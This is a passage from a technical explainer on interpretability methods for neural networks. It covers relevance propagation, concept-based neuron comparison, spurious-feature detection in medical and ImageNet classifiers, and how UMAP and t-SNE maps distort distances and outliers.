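2. P's total of 11 came from the streaks neuron (6) and the hair neuron (5), which receive relevances of 6 and 5.
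3. Q's total of 7 came from the band-aid neuron (2) and the hair neuron (5). Q's relevance is negative, so they receive −2 and −5.
4. Adding these up gives 6 for streaks, −2 for band-aids and 0 for hair.

The relevances sum to 4, the same as the score. This property, called conservation, holds because each step divides up all of R_j. A neuron with positive relevance raised the score, and one with negative relevance lowered it.

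In this network, each neuron's relevance also equals the amount the score would fall if we deleted the neuron. This isn't true in general, because LRP divides up the score that the network produced and can miss a neuron whose effect is to keep another one off. Suppose the next layer has another neuron, T, which takes 4 times the streaks activation minus 2 times the hair activation, applies a ReLU and adds the result to the score. On this photograph T's input is 8 − 10 = −2, so T is off and no relevance flows through it. The hair neuron's relevance is still 0, but deleting that neuron would turn T on and raise the score from 4 to 12.

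### Following one neuron at a time

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, restricts the backward pass to chosen neurons. At a given layer, the analyst sets the relevance of every other neuron to zero and continues backwards with the same rule. In the small network, keeping only P gives 6 for streaks, 0 for band-aids and 5 for hair. Keeping only Q gives 0, −2 and −5. The two results add up to the ordinary relevances, but they also show the hair neuron's opposite contributions, which cancel to 0 in the total.

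If the restricted pass continues to the pixels, it produces a heatmap of one neuron's contribution to one prediction, with values that sum to that neuron's relevance. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary LRP heatmap mostly highlighted the bird's head, without showing which of its features mattered. CRP split the prediction into channels for dotted plumage, a red spot and black eyes, among others, and showed that the dots contributed most.

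Achtibat and colleagues tested whether such explanations help non-experts. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked groups of 25 people to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP heatmaps and example images, participants recognised an effect 89% of the time and correctly ruled one out 73% of the time. With Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, the figures were 75% and 53%. Guessing would give 50% for both. Participants nevertheless rated the CRP explanations as the least clear.

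### Choosing example images by relevance

Relevance maximisation (RelMax), also from Achtibat and colleagues, illustrates a neuron with the images on which its relevance for a chosen class is highest, rather than those that activate it most. As with activations, the analyst can sum the relevance over all positions in the image or take the largest value.

The two selections can lead to different interpretations. In one ImageNet classifier, several channels contributed to the class "safe" (the kind with a lock) by responding to a watermark on the photograph. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detected white strokes, but the images on which the channels were most relevant showed that the network mainly used them for written characters.

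RelMax can also produce a separate set of images for each class. One of the watermark channels, number 361, helped the network recognise mops, screws and whistles by the watermarks on their photographs. For the class "puma" it picked up whiskers, and for "spiderweb" the web itself. The neuron was therefore spurious for some classes and valid for others, a difference that could not be seen from its activations alone.

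### From relevances to distances

In their 2025 work on medical classifiers, Pahde and colleagues turn relevances into a map of neurons. They credit the procedure to *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, although the searches described there involve inspecting individual neurons with CRP and clustering images. The 2025 procedure follows the general steps for comparing neurons, using relevance profiles and images of a single class. For each image, LRP passes the class score back to the chosen layer, where each channel receives a grid of relevances, one for each position. Pooling reduces each grid to a single number, and these numbers fill the matrix R. The cosine distances between the columns of R form D, which they project onto a plane to look for isolated neurons.

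The method pools each neuron's grid of relevances by taking the largest value, which treats positive and negative relevance differently. If a neuron's relevances at three positions are −5, −3 and 0, the largest is 0, so the neuron appears to have had no effect even though it lowered the score. Summing would give −8 and keep the evidence against the class.

An example with four photographs of harmless moles and the score for "mole" shows what relevance can add. Two neurons respond to features of the lesion and a third responds to band-aids. The next layer has two neurons, each followed by a ReLU. One receives the sum of the two lesion activations minus twice the band-aid activation, and the other receives the band-aid activation. The mole score is the sum of their outputs. Each cell in the table lists the values for lesion neuron 1, lesion neuron 2 and the band-aid neuron, in that order.

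| Photograph | Activations | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 4, 3, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Another mole | 3, 4, 0 | 3, 4, 0 |
| Mole beside a band-aid | 4, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 5 |
| Another mole beside a band-aid | 3, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |

The lesion neurons fire on all four photographs, but when a band-aid is present, the next-layer neuron that depends on them switches off. The lesion neurons' relevance then drops to 0, and the band-aid accounts for the whole score. The network has learned a shortcut that uses the band-aid instead of the lesion.

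The two lesion neurons are close by either measure, with a cosine distance of 0.02 for activations and 0.04 for relevances. The band-aid neuron is only 0.29 from each of them by activation, because all three fire on the last two photographs, but its distance from both is 1 by relevance. An outlier search would therefore find it more easily with relevance profiles.

The example uses images of one class and the score for that class. If the analyst added melanoma photographs and computed relevance for each image from the score for its own diagnosis, neurons that the network uses only for melanoma would have relevance only in the melanoma rows. They would be at distance 1 from both lesion neurons in the table, and the map would tend to split into one cluster per diagnosis. The band-aid neuron's distance of 1 from the lesion neurons would then no longer stand out, which is why Pahde and colleagues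 search one class at a time.

Fixing the class also limits what a search can find. The search on melanoma images found neurons for rulers and a bluish tint, for instance, while the band-aid neurons appeared in the search on ordinary moles. An auditor therefore has to repeat the search for every class of interest. In each search, some neurons may have no relevance on any image. Their cosine distances are undefined, so the auditor has to leave them out.

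### When relevance adds information

In the layer just before the output, relevance may add almost nothing. Suppose the score for the chosen class on image t is a weighted sum of the layer's activations:

s(t) = Σ_i w_i a_i(t)

Under the basic rule, the relevance of neuron i is its contribution divided by the total, times the score. The total is the score, so the two cancel:

R_i(t) = (w_i a_i(t) / s(t)) × s(t) = w_i a_i(t)

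The weight w_i is the same for every image, so a neuron's relevance profile is its activation profile multiplied by a constant. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the constant, and only its sign matters:

cos(R_i, R_j) = cos(A_i, A_j) if w_i and w_j have the same sign, and −cos(A_i, A_j) if they have opposite signs

where A_i and R_i are the activation and relevance profiles of neuron i. (If the score also includes a constant term, the result is exact only when that term keeps its own share of the relevance.)

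For two neurons that both raise the score, the relevance distance is therefore the same as the activation distance. If one raises the score and the other lowers it, an activation distance of 0.04 becomes a relevance distance of 1.96. Relevance distance can therefore reveal opposite effects that activation distance misses. Casper and colleagues' constructed network contained pairs of identical neurons whose large outgoing weights nearly cancelled. Such a pair would have an activation distance of 0 but a relevance distance of 2 in the last layer. Max-pooling could lose this information, because a neuron with a negative weight has no positive relevance anywhere.

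In earlier layers, the multiplier can change from image to image. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write relevance as a neuron's activation times a propagation coefficient, which summarises how later layers process that activation. The coefficient is the fixed weight w_i just before a linear output, but further back it depends on which later neurons are active. In the table of moles, the coefficient of both lesion neurons is 1 on the first two photographs and 0 on the last two, which is why the relevance distances differ from the activation distances.

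A different propagation rule can change the distances even in the last layer. The gamma rule emphasizes positive contributions. With γ = 1, it doubles every positive weight when dividing up the score. Suppose two neurons have weights 1 and −1, and their activations are (4, 0) on one image and (4, 3) on another, so the scores are 4 and 1. The basic rule gives the first neuron a relevance of 4 on both images. The gamma rule also gives it 4 on the first image, but 8/(8 − 3) × 1 = 1.6 on the second. The second neuron's relevance is 0 on the first image under both rules, but on the second image it changes from −3 to −0.6. The cosine distance between the two neurons falls from 1.71 to 1.37.

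Mixing classes has a similar effect because each class has its own weights. A neuron with a weight of 1 for melanoma and −1 for mole might have an activation of 2 on a photograph of a melanoma and on a photograph of a mole. If the analyst computes relevance for each photograph's own class, the neuron's relevance is 2 for the melanoma and −2 for the mole, even though the activations are identical.

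Pahde and colleagues studied neurons after the third of their network's four blocks, so the fourth block still lay between those neurons and the output. On that layer, DORA and the relevance distances both flagged neurons for rulers, but DORA also flagged some for white hair and the relevance distances some for a bluish tint. The comparison does not isolate the effect of relevance, because DORA also uses different inputs and a different distance.

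### Comparing images instead of neurons

Comparing the columns of R shows how neurons differ, and in the table of moles it identifies the band-aid neuron. The rows can also be compared, to show how images differ in the reasons for their scores. In the same table, the two photographs without band-aids are 0.04 apart, the two with band-aids are 0 apart, and the two groups are 1 apart, so comparing rows identifies the photographs that contain band-aids.

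Row comparison is the basis of Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. They grouped heatmaps of the input pixels with spectral clustering, which builds groups from links between near neighbours, and found that a classifier was recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. Heatmaps work best when an artefact is always in a similar place, so later researchers also applied SpRAy to the relevances of hidden neurons.

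With real data, one direction can find an artefact that the other misses. *Reveal to Revise* examined networks that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, which makes the "L" larger for younger children, so a network can estimate age from the size of the letter. Pahde and colleagues discovered this shortcut by inspecting individual neurons with CRP, but found no corresponding cluster with SpRAy.

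The reverse happened with chest X-rays in the 2025 work. Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the images that showed an enlarged heart, and the network learned to rely on the brightness. Comparing rows revealed a clear outlier cluster of brightened images, but comparing columns revealed no outlier neurons. The artefact was not obvious even in the example images for neurons that the network used on the brightened X-rays.

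They also added a constant signal to half of the heart recordings with one particular diagnosis. The affected recordings formed a coherent group, but not an outlying one, because they were as common as the unaffected recordings. The neurons that responded to the signal did stand out. For artefacts this common, Pahde and colleagues suggest another method for rows, Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations (PCX). It divides the images into clusters and treats the centre of each as a typical way of reaching the answer. One cluster contained half of the test recordings, the same share that had the added signal.

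Comparing rows takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large. The chest X-ray collection had 28,878 images, which make 417 million pairs. Choosing a single class reduces that number. The size of the neuron matrix depends only on the layer, not on the number of images.

### How reliable the relevances are

LRP is a family of rules, and analysts usually combine several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that using different rules in different layers reflects a model's behaviour better than any single rule. It also warns that some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. If such a rule were applied to neurons, it could give an unused neuron a relevance profile that looks meaningful.

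The choice of rules also depends on the design of the network. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selected a separate combination of rules for each of three models that analyse gene activity in cells. It masked the genes that each method ranked most relevant to see which ranking best matched the model's behaviour.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that suitable rules make a difference. They gave language models sentences about one person handing an object to another and had them name the recipient. To measure a component's contribution, they replaced its activations with those from a sentence in which the two people had swapped roles, and recorded how the output changed. They then predicted these changes without making the replacements, using either gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change, or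 LRP's propagation coefficients. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.006 with gradients and 0.956 with LRP.

This supports the part of relevance that activation lacks, the propagation coefficient. However, the experiment covers one simple task, the advantage was smaller for some other components, and the rules were designed for that kind of language model. It also doesn't show that every version of LRP works well. In a ReLU network without constant terms, using the basic rule throughout gives the same result as multiplying each activation by its gradient. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) tested gradient-based maps of this kind on a network that classifies brain recordings. Disrupting the input in the order given by the maps, averaged over many recordings, did only slightly better than disrupting it in a random order.

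Whether an explanation counts as reliable also depends on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names and checks whether the score stays high. Another deletes those parts and checks whether the score falls. Suppose a photograph contains two signs of melanoma, either of which is enough for a high score, and the explanation names only one. The explanation passes the first test because the score stays high when only that sign remains, but it fails the second because the other sign keeps the score high when the named one is deleted.

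Shanklin and colleagues study explanations in terms of inputs, but the same conflict can arise for neurons. If two neurons supply the same information, either one may be enough on its own, so deleting just one may change little. The outlier search relies on over-parameterised layers, which are likely to contain many such pairs.

None of these tests measures the distances between relevance profiles, and an error in the relevances does not always affect them. A neuron's cosine distances stay the same if a rule doubles its relevance on every image, but can change if the rule doubles it on only some images. An analyst can check for such changes by recomputing D with a second set of rules and seeing whether the same neurons remain isolated.

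## Comparing neurons by the meaning of their strongest inputs

SemanticLens, a method by Dreyer and colleagues, computes the distances between neurons from their strongest images. With activation and relevance profiles, a person looks at these images only after the distances have picked out a neuron. SemanticLens passes a neuron's strongest images through a separate pretrained network, the encoder, which turns each image into a vector called an embedding. The neuron's profile is the average of these embeddings. Two neurons are close if their strongest images show similar things.

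Comparing the average embeddings of neurons' strongest inputs can separate neurons that have similar activation profiles. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of one neuron for noses and another for eyes. Both fire on nearly every photograph of a face, so their activation profiles nearly match although their concepts differ. Conversely, if two neurons respond to irregular streaks but never on the same photograph, their activation profiles are at a cosine distance of 1, while their average embeddings may be almost identical.

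### From images to a profile

The profile of neuron k takes four steps:

1. Run a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest pooled activation. Dreyer and colleagues kept 50 per neuron for their maps of ImageNet classifiers and 30 by default elsewhere. For the skin-lesion classifier they kept 20, because its test set has only 2,533 images.
2. Crop each image to the part that activated the neuron. CRP supplies a heatmap for the neuron, and the crop takes in everything above 1% of the heatmap's highest value. This is what separates noses from eyes.
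3. Pass the crops through the encoder F.
4. Average the embeddings over the set of crops E_k:

ϑ_k = (1 / |E_k|) Σ_{x in E_k} F(x)

Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds, since one dog might be in a garden and the next on a sofa. The distance between two neurons is one minus the cosine similarity between their averages.

The encoder for ImageNet classifiers was usually Mobile-CLIP, a lightweight relative of CLIP. For skin lesions, it was a CLIP model trained on photographs of them. These encoders place text and images in the same space, so a neuron's profile can be compared with a phrase.

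### Searching, naming and mapping

To search for a concept, embed a phrase such as "a photo of a watermark" and compute a score for every neuron:

score(k) = cos(ϑ_k, phrase) − cos(ϑ_k, phrase with the concept left out)

The subtraction removes similarity that comes only from words like "photo". In ResNet50v2, a more thoroughly trained version of the ImageNet classifier ResNet50, a search for "person" returned one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network also used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. A search for watermarks also worked, whereas earlier researchers had found watermark neurons more or less by chance.

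Naming neurons works the same way, with a list of phrases as the possible labels. Each neuron gets the best-scoring label, or none if every score is too low. Neurons without a label can be the most interesting. Among the neurons that ResNet50v2 used for the class "ox", three matched nothing on the list. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images for these neurons and found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which correlate with oxen in the dataset.

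For an overview, they projected the profiles with UMAP, divided them into 160 clusters and gave each cluster its two best labels. In the ResNet50 map, one cluster far from the others contains neurons that respond to Chinese text, a known spurious correlation in ImageNet.

The labels affected the cluster's name but not its position. The list of several hundred labels happened to include "chinese text". Without it, the nearest match might have been "lettering texture", and the auditor would have had to open the images to learn more.

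Neurons that respond to Chinese text probably stand out because most of the layer responds to animals, plants and objects. A palm-tree neuron would probably sit among the other plant neurons, even though palm trees are just as spurious a cue for oxen. An outlier search on these profiles is therefore more likely to find artefacts that differ from the layer's usual subjects.

### Comparing different networks

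Activation profiles from two networks are comparable only if both networks processed the same images. Embeddings from a single encoder can be compared even if the images differed, and also across layers. To compare whole layers, Dreyer and colleagues match each neuron in one network with its most similar neuron in the other and average these similarities. By this measure, the last feature layer of ResNet50 was more similar to that of VGG-16 than to that of ResNet34, even though VGG-16 has a different design and ResNet34 is a smaller network from the same family.

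Individual neurons can also be matched. ResNet50 has a neuron for mop-like textures that it uses both for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. ResNet50v2, which was trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 90, has a neuron specific to the Komondor.

### An encoder trained on the network's own neurons

For an earlier tool, *VISCUIT*, Lee, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder specifically to tell neurons apart, instead of using a general-purpose one. They were examining a classifier that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and wanted to highlight neurons that respond to the same concept.

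They first collected small patches for each neuron. From each of the neuron's ten strongest images they cut 32 random squares, 30 pixels wide, ran the squares through the classifier and kept the ten that activated the neuron most. Then they trained a copy of the classifier to turn patches into vectors. The training data were 10,000 pairs of patches from the same neuron and 10,000 from different neurons, and the loss was

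−Σ_{same neuron} log(V_i · V_j) − Σ_{different neurons} log(1 − V_i · V_j)

where V_i and V_j are the vectors of the two patches, scaled to length 1. The loss falls when patches from one neuron have an inner product near 1 and patches from different neurons have one near 0.

The method groups neurons one at a time. Each neuron joins the existing group with which its patches have the highest inner product, if that product exceeds 0.9. Otherwise it starts a new group. Lee and colleagues set the threshold high to avoid merging neurons with different concepts.

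Training counts two duplicate neurons as "different neurons", so it pushes apart any such pair in the training data, even though the method should group them. The damage is limited because random pairs will seldom be duplicates. Lee and colleagues illustrate the tool with two invented users and do not measure how good the groups are. The encoder also has no link to text, so a person has to name each group.

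### When one neuron has two concepts

As with the EA distance, averaging works badly for polysemantic neurons. For example, an encoder with only two dimensions might embed a picture of a dog as (1, 0), a picture of snow as (0, 1) and a picture of a dog in snow as (0.71, 0.71). If 25 of a neuron's strongest images show dogs indoors and 25 show empty snowfields, their average is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the profile of a neuron that responds only to dogs in snow. The distance between the two neurons is 0, so they look like duplicates even though they share no images.

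Dreyer and colleagues have two measures that recover some of the lost information. Clarity is the average cosine between all pairs of a neuron's n image embeddings:

clarity = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(v_i, v_j)

For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm splits the images into two groups. The measure compares the sums of their embeddings:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(sum of group 1, sum of group 2)

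In the two-dimensional example, if the clustering separates dogs from snow, the values are as follows:

| The neuron's 50 images | Distance from a pure dog neuron | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dogs in snow | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 dogs, 25 snowfields | 0.29 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 45 dogs, 5 snowfields | 0.006 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 49 dogs, 1 snowfield | 0.0002 | 0.96 | 1 |

When a neuron's strongest inputs are 45 images of dogs and 5 of snowfields, the second concept barely shows in the profile, and clarity is still fairly high. Only the polysemanticity score clearly indicates a mixture. But that score doesn't account for the size of the groups, so a single stray image can raise it as much as an even mixture would.

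### Redundancy and what the measures found

Redundancy describes a whole layer of m neurons. It is the average similarity between each neuron and its nearest neighbour:

redundancy = (1 / m) Σ_k max_{j≠k} cos(ϑ_k, ϑ_j)

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the cosine similarities are 0.9 between the first and second, 0.3 between the first and third, and 0.2 between the second and third. The nearest-neighbour similarities are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Redundancy is their mean, 0.7, not the share of neurons that are redundant. It tends to rise with the size of the layer, because adding neurons can bring a neuron's nearest neighbour closer but never move it further away. This effect alone may explain some of the extra redundancy that Dreyer and colleagues measured in wide networks.

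An experiment tested what affects the measures, using the second-to-last layer of four networks trained on 26 ImageNet classes. The encoder was DINOv2, which handles only images. The largest changes came from a sparsity penalty, which discourages large activations during training. Each table cell gives the value without the penalty, then with it.

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
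|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.67 | 0.84, 0.45 |
| ResNet50 | 0.48, 0.56 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.89, 0.71 |
| VGG-13 | 0.42, 0.52 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.82, 0.53 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.85, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.83 |

Clarity rose in all four networks and redundancy fell in three. The skin-lesion classifier also had a sparsity penalty, though a much weaker one. Its neurons may therefore have been easier to interpret than those of an ordinary medical classifier.

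By contrast, redundancy rose when the networks had the easier task of sorting animals from objects. It went from 0.84 to 0.95 in ResNet34 and from 0.88 to 0.94 in ResNet50, but barely changed in VGG-13. Dropout, which switched off a random 40% of the neurons at each training step, raised redundancy from 0.82 to 0.85 in VGG-13 and made little difference in the ResNets.

The polysemanticity values raise a concern about the whole approach. Without the penalty, they are all above 0.8, so the two halves of a typical neuron's images have an average cosine below 0.2. Stray images may account for some of this, but the averaging problem still seems common, at least in these small-scale networks.

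Among popular pretrained ImageNet classifiers, ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of tiles. The transformers have no ReLU before their last layer, so a neuron can carry information in its negative values too. Dreyer and colleagues therefore treated each transformer neuron as two, one for its highest activations and one for its lowest.

### Do people see the same similarities?

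Dreyer and colleagues tested their embeddings by asking people to compare the images of many pairs of hidden neurons, which nobody had done for EA distances. They drew random pairs of neurons and showed participants three sets of ten images, two from one neuron and one from the other. Participants picked the odd set out and rated how similar it was to the rest. Computed similarity correlated with these ratings, and separate studies of clarity and polysemanticity gave similar results, with correlations above 0.74. The polysemanticity measure matched people's judgements of whether a neuron had several themes better than the clarity measure did.

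Participants found the odd set 85.6% of the time, and the embeddings more than 97% of the time. The participants were paid online workers with a reason to hurry, and only 59 of 108 submissions passed the quality filter. Random pairs are also mostly easy to tell apart, because their concepts are usually unrelated. Redundancy is harder to judge between neurons with similar concepts, such as two that respond to slightly different kinds of streak.

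The study tests whether the encoder matches people's judgments about images, so it can't show that two neurons have the same function. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate this with the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish, which are similar in meaning but may have quite different functions in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

### What the encoder and the top images leave out

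If the encoder gives two things nearly the same embedding, the neurons for them end up close together. A general-purpose encoder might do this with a blue-white veil, which is a sign of melanoma, and a bluish tint from the camera, which is an artefact. An encoder can also have learned spurious correlations of its own. Dreyer and colleagues recommend choosing an encoder that suits the subject, but acknowledge that none may exist for some specialised subjects.

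The profile also uses only 50 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images (0.1%) and does not record how strongly they activated the neuron. Like the EA distance, it misses moderate activations and includes arbitrary images when a neuron is rarely active. Arbitrary images were less of a problem in the skin-lesion classifier, where the twentieth-strongest image still reached over 40% of the highest activation on average.

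### How far to trust a label

A label can fit all of a neuron's strongest images and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets, in a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron's three strongest images are the dogs and the cat, which are all animals as well as pets. If a label's score is the share of strongest images it fits, "animal" and "pet" both score 100%. "Animal" is too general, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo do not activate the neuron, but we can only find this out by checking those images too.

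Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of 18 scoring methods. Each test starts with a correct label, recorded as a list of the inputs that contain the concept. In one test they doubled the list by adding random inputs, which imitates a label that is too general. In the other they removed a random half of the list, which imitates a label that is too specific. A good scoring method should give a lower score after either change. One method, which measures the share of a neuron's strongest inputs that fit the label, gave lower scores for 99% of neurons when entries were removed but for none when entries were added. Only five methods passed both tests, among them Pearson correlation over the whole dataset. Correlation failed when half of its sample consisted of the strongest inputs, a common way to save money. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a method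 is reliable.

SemanticLens labels come from top images alone, so they can have the same error. All twenty images for a "red skin" neuron may show red skin even though the neuron doesn't respond to most other images of red skin. For a polysemantic neuron, the usual error is the opposite: the label is too specific because it names only one of the neuron's concepts.

Dreyer and colleagues tested their labels by having an image generator make 40 pictures for each one. They measured the neuron's average response to these pictures, scaled so that the label with the weakest response scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. In the last feature layer of ResNet50v2, with ImageNet class names as labels, SemanticLens scored 0.75, compared with 0.80 for INVERT, 0.71 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.06 for random labels. With a list of 1,344 finer labels, which included object parts, colours and textures,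 SemanticLens dropped to 0.45. After the first of the network's four blocks, it scored 0.53 on that list and random labels scored 0.51, so labels from this list are nearly uninformative there.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated pictures have their own bias. Pictures of dogs would strongly activate the pet neuron, so "dog" would score well, but the test would not reveal that the neuron also responds to cats.

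A safer way to check the label "band-aid" is to mark whether each photograph in an ordinary test set contains a band-aid, including photographs that leave the neuron inactive, and correlate these marks with the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scoring methods on neurons whose concepts they knew. On a scale where 1 means that every correct label outscored every incorrect one, correlation had the best result, 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the share of strongest inputs that fit the label.

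## From a distance matrix to a map and a list of outliers

A layer's distance matrix D has too many entries to read, so analysts usually draw it as a map, compute an outlier score for each neuron, or do both.

No flat map can show all the distances correctly. Three neurons at distance 1 from each other can be drawn as a triangle, but no point in the plane is at distance 1 from all three, so a fourth equally distant neuron can't be placed. A layer can contain hundreds of neurons that are about equally far apart, so a map of it has to distort most of the distances. Mapping methods differ in which distances they are designed to preserve.

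### How UMAP draws a map

UMAP concentrates on each neuron's nearest neighbours. As McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) explain in *UMAP*, it first builds a network of links between neighbours and then looks for a layout that fits the network:

1. For each neuron i, find its k nearest neighbours in D. Write d_ij for the distance from i to j, and r_i for the distance from i to its nearest neighbour.
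2. Give the link from i to each neighbour j a strength of u(i→j) = exp(−(d_ij − r_i) / σ_i). The nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1. The scale σ_i is the value that makes the k strengths add up to log₂ k.
3. Combine the two directions into one strength, u_ij = u(i→j) + u(j→i) − u(i→j) × u(j→i). If the strengths were probabilities, this would be the probability that at least one of the two links exists.
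4. Place the neurons on a plane. Two neurons at distance δ on the map have a map strength of v_ij = 1 / (1 + a δ^(2b)), which falls as they move apart. The constants a and b depend on a setting described below.
5. Move the points to make the map strengths match the link strengths, by reducing the cross-entropy:

Σ_ij [ u_ij log(u_ij / v_ij) + (1 − u_ij) log((1 − u_ij) / (1 − v_ij)) ]

The first term is large when strongly linked neurons are far apart on the map, and the second is large when unlinked neurons are close together. In effect, linked neurons attract each other and unlinked ones repel each other. To save time, UMAP computes the repulsion only for a random sample of pairs, so two runs can produce different maps.

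Because of step 2, the map can hide how far away an outlier is. Suppose five neurons lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k is 3. The last neuron's nearest neighbours are at distances 7, 8 and 9. Subtracting r_i = 7 leaves 0, 1 and 2, which gives link strengths of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The first neuron's nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, which also leave 0, 1 and 2 and give the same strengths. None of the other four neurons has the last one among its three nearest neighbours. Moving the last neuron from 10 to 1,000 would therefore leave every link in the network unchanged, so the move itself would not change UMAP's map.

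A group of neurons can stand out more clearly than a single one. If a group has more than k members and they are all closer to each other than to the rest of the layer, all their links stay within the group. Unless an outside neuron links to the group, no attraction pulls it towards the rest of the map, and repulsion pushes it away. The two isolated groups that Pahde and colleagues found, for rulers and for a bluish tint, may have stood out partly for this reason.

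Two settings matter most. The number of neighbours k determines the scale of the structure that the map shows. A small k preserves fine detail, but tends to break the network into many separate pieces and can make random noise look like structure. McInnes and colleagues demonstrate this with points scattered evenly through a cube, which have no clusters. Min-dist, which they call "an essentially aesthetic parameter", determines how tightly points can pack together on the map, and the constants a and b follow from it.

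The user also has to specify that the input is a distance matrix. By default, the software treats each row as a list of coordinates and computes new distances between the rows, so the map would show which neurons have similar rows in D instead of which neurons are close.

### How t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE is older than UMAP and also focuses on neighbours, but it uses probabilities. For each neuron i, it turns the distances to all other neurons into probabilities that add up to 1:

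p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{l≠i} exp(−d_il² / 2σ_i²)

The main setting, perplexity, is roughly the number of neighbours that count. If a neuron's probability were spread evenly over 30 others, the perplexity would be 30. t-SNE chooses each σ_i to give every neuron the perplexity that the analyst asked for. It then averages the two directions and divides by the number of neurons m, so that the probabilities P_ij for the whole layer add up to 1:

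P_ij = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2m

On the map, the probability Q_ij of a pair at distance δ is proportional to 1 / (1 + δ²). t-SNE moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

Σ_ij P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

A pair with a large P_ij and a small Q_ij adds a lot to this sum, so t-SNE strongly penalizes separating neighbours. Drawing two distant neurons close together adds much less.

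Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* how much information the probabilities lose. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and denominator of p(j | i) by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). The factor cancels, so t-SNE's possible maps don't change.

For neurons, this means that a t-SNE map cannot distinguish a layer of near-duplicates from a layer of unrelated neurons. Suppose a layer has two groups, with a correlation of 0.98 between neurons in the same group and 0.94 between neurons in different groups. With the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2), the squared distances are 0.01 and 0.03. In a second layer, the corresponding correlations are 0.02 and −0.02, so the squared distances are 0.49 and 0.51. Both squared distances are larger by 0.48 in the second layer, so t-SNE can draw the same two clusters for both layers. An engineer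 might be able to remove most of the first layer as redundant, but probably not much of the second.

Similarly, adding a constant to every distance (not squared distance) doesn't change UMAP's links, because step 2 subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour.

### What the maps distort

Bergam and colleagues tested this on measurements of 2,638 cells. They built an "impostor" dataset that kept the order of nearest neighbours but made the distances between points almost equal. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets were nearly indistinguishable. The UMAP maps also looked much alike, although the clusters changed position.

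When all distances are nearly equal, tiny differences between them can determine the layout of the map. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by about 1% and obtained very different t-SNE maps. UMAP was also very unstable on these datasets. Distances between neurons can be nearly equal too, because any two uncorrelated neurons have a Pearson distance of 0.71. An analyst can check for this before drawing a map by plotting a histogram of the values in D. If most of them lie in a narrow band, clusters on the map may reflect very small differences in distance.

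A single point can also disrupt a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the average of all 400. In so many dimensions, that point was closer to most of the others than they were to each other, so it became their nearest neighbour, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. A single added point affected UMAP less. A neuron whose profile is close to the layer's average might have the same effect on a t-SNE map.

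Extreme outliers, however, have little effect on the map, which makes them hard to see. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the greatest distance among those points (or by 1 if that distance is smaller). For the neurons at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, this is 7/3, or about 2.3. If the last neuron is at 1,000 instead, it is about 332. Bergam and colleagues prove that for large datasets no finished t-SNE map can have a value much above 3.3, because an outlier's probabilities p(j | i) still add up to 1, so t-SNE has to place it fairly close to some other point.

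In practice, Bergam and colleagues seldom saw a value above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary records, while principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which it varies most, kept them mostly separate. They conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers. Their proof doesn't cover UMAP, but they report preliminary experiments suggesting that similar methods may share the problems, and the UMAP example with the neuron at 1,000 is consistent with this.

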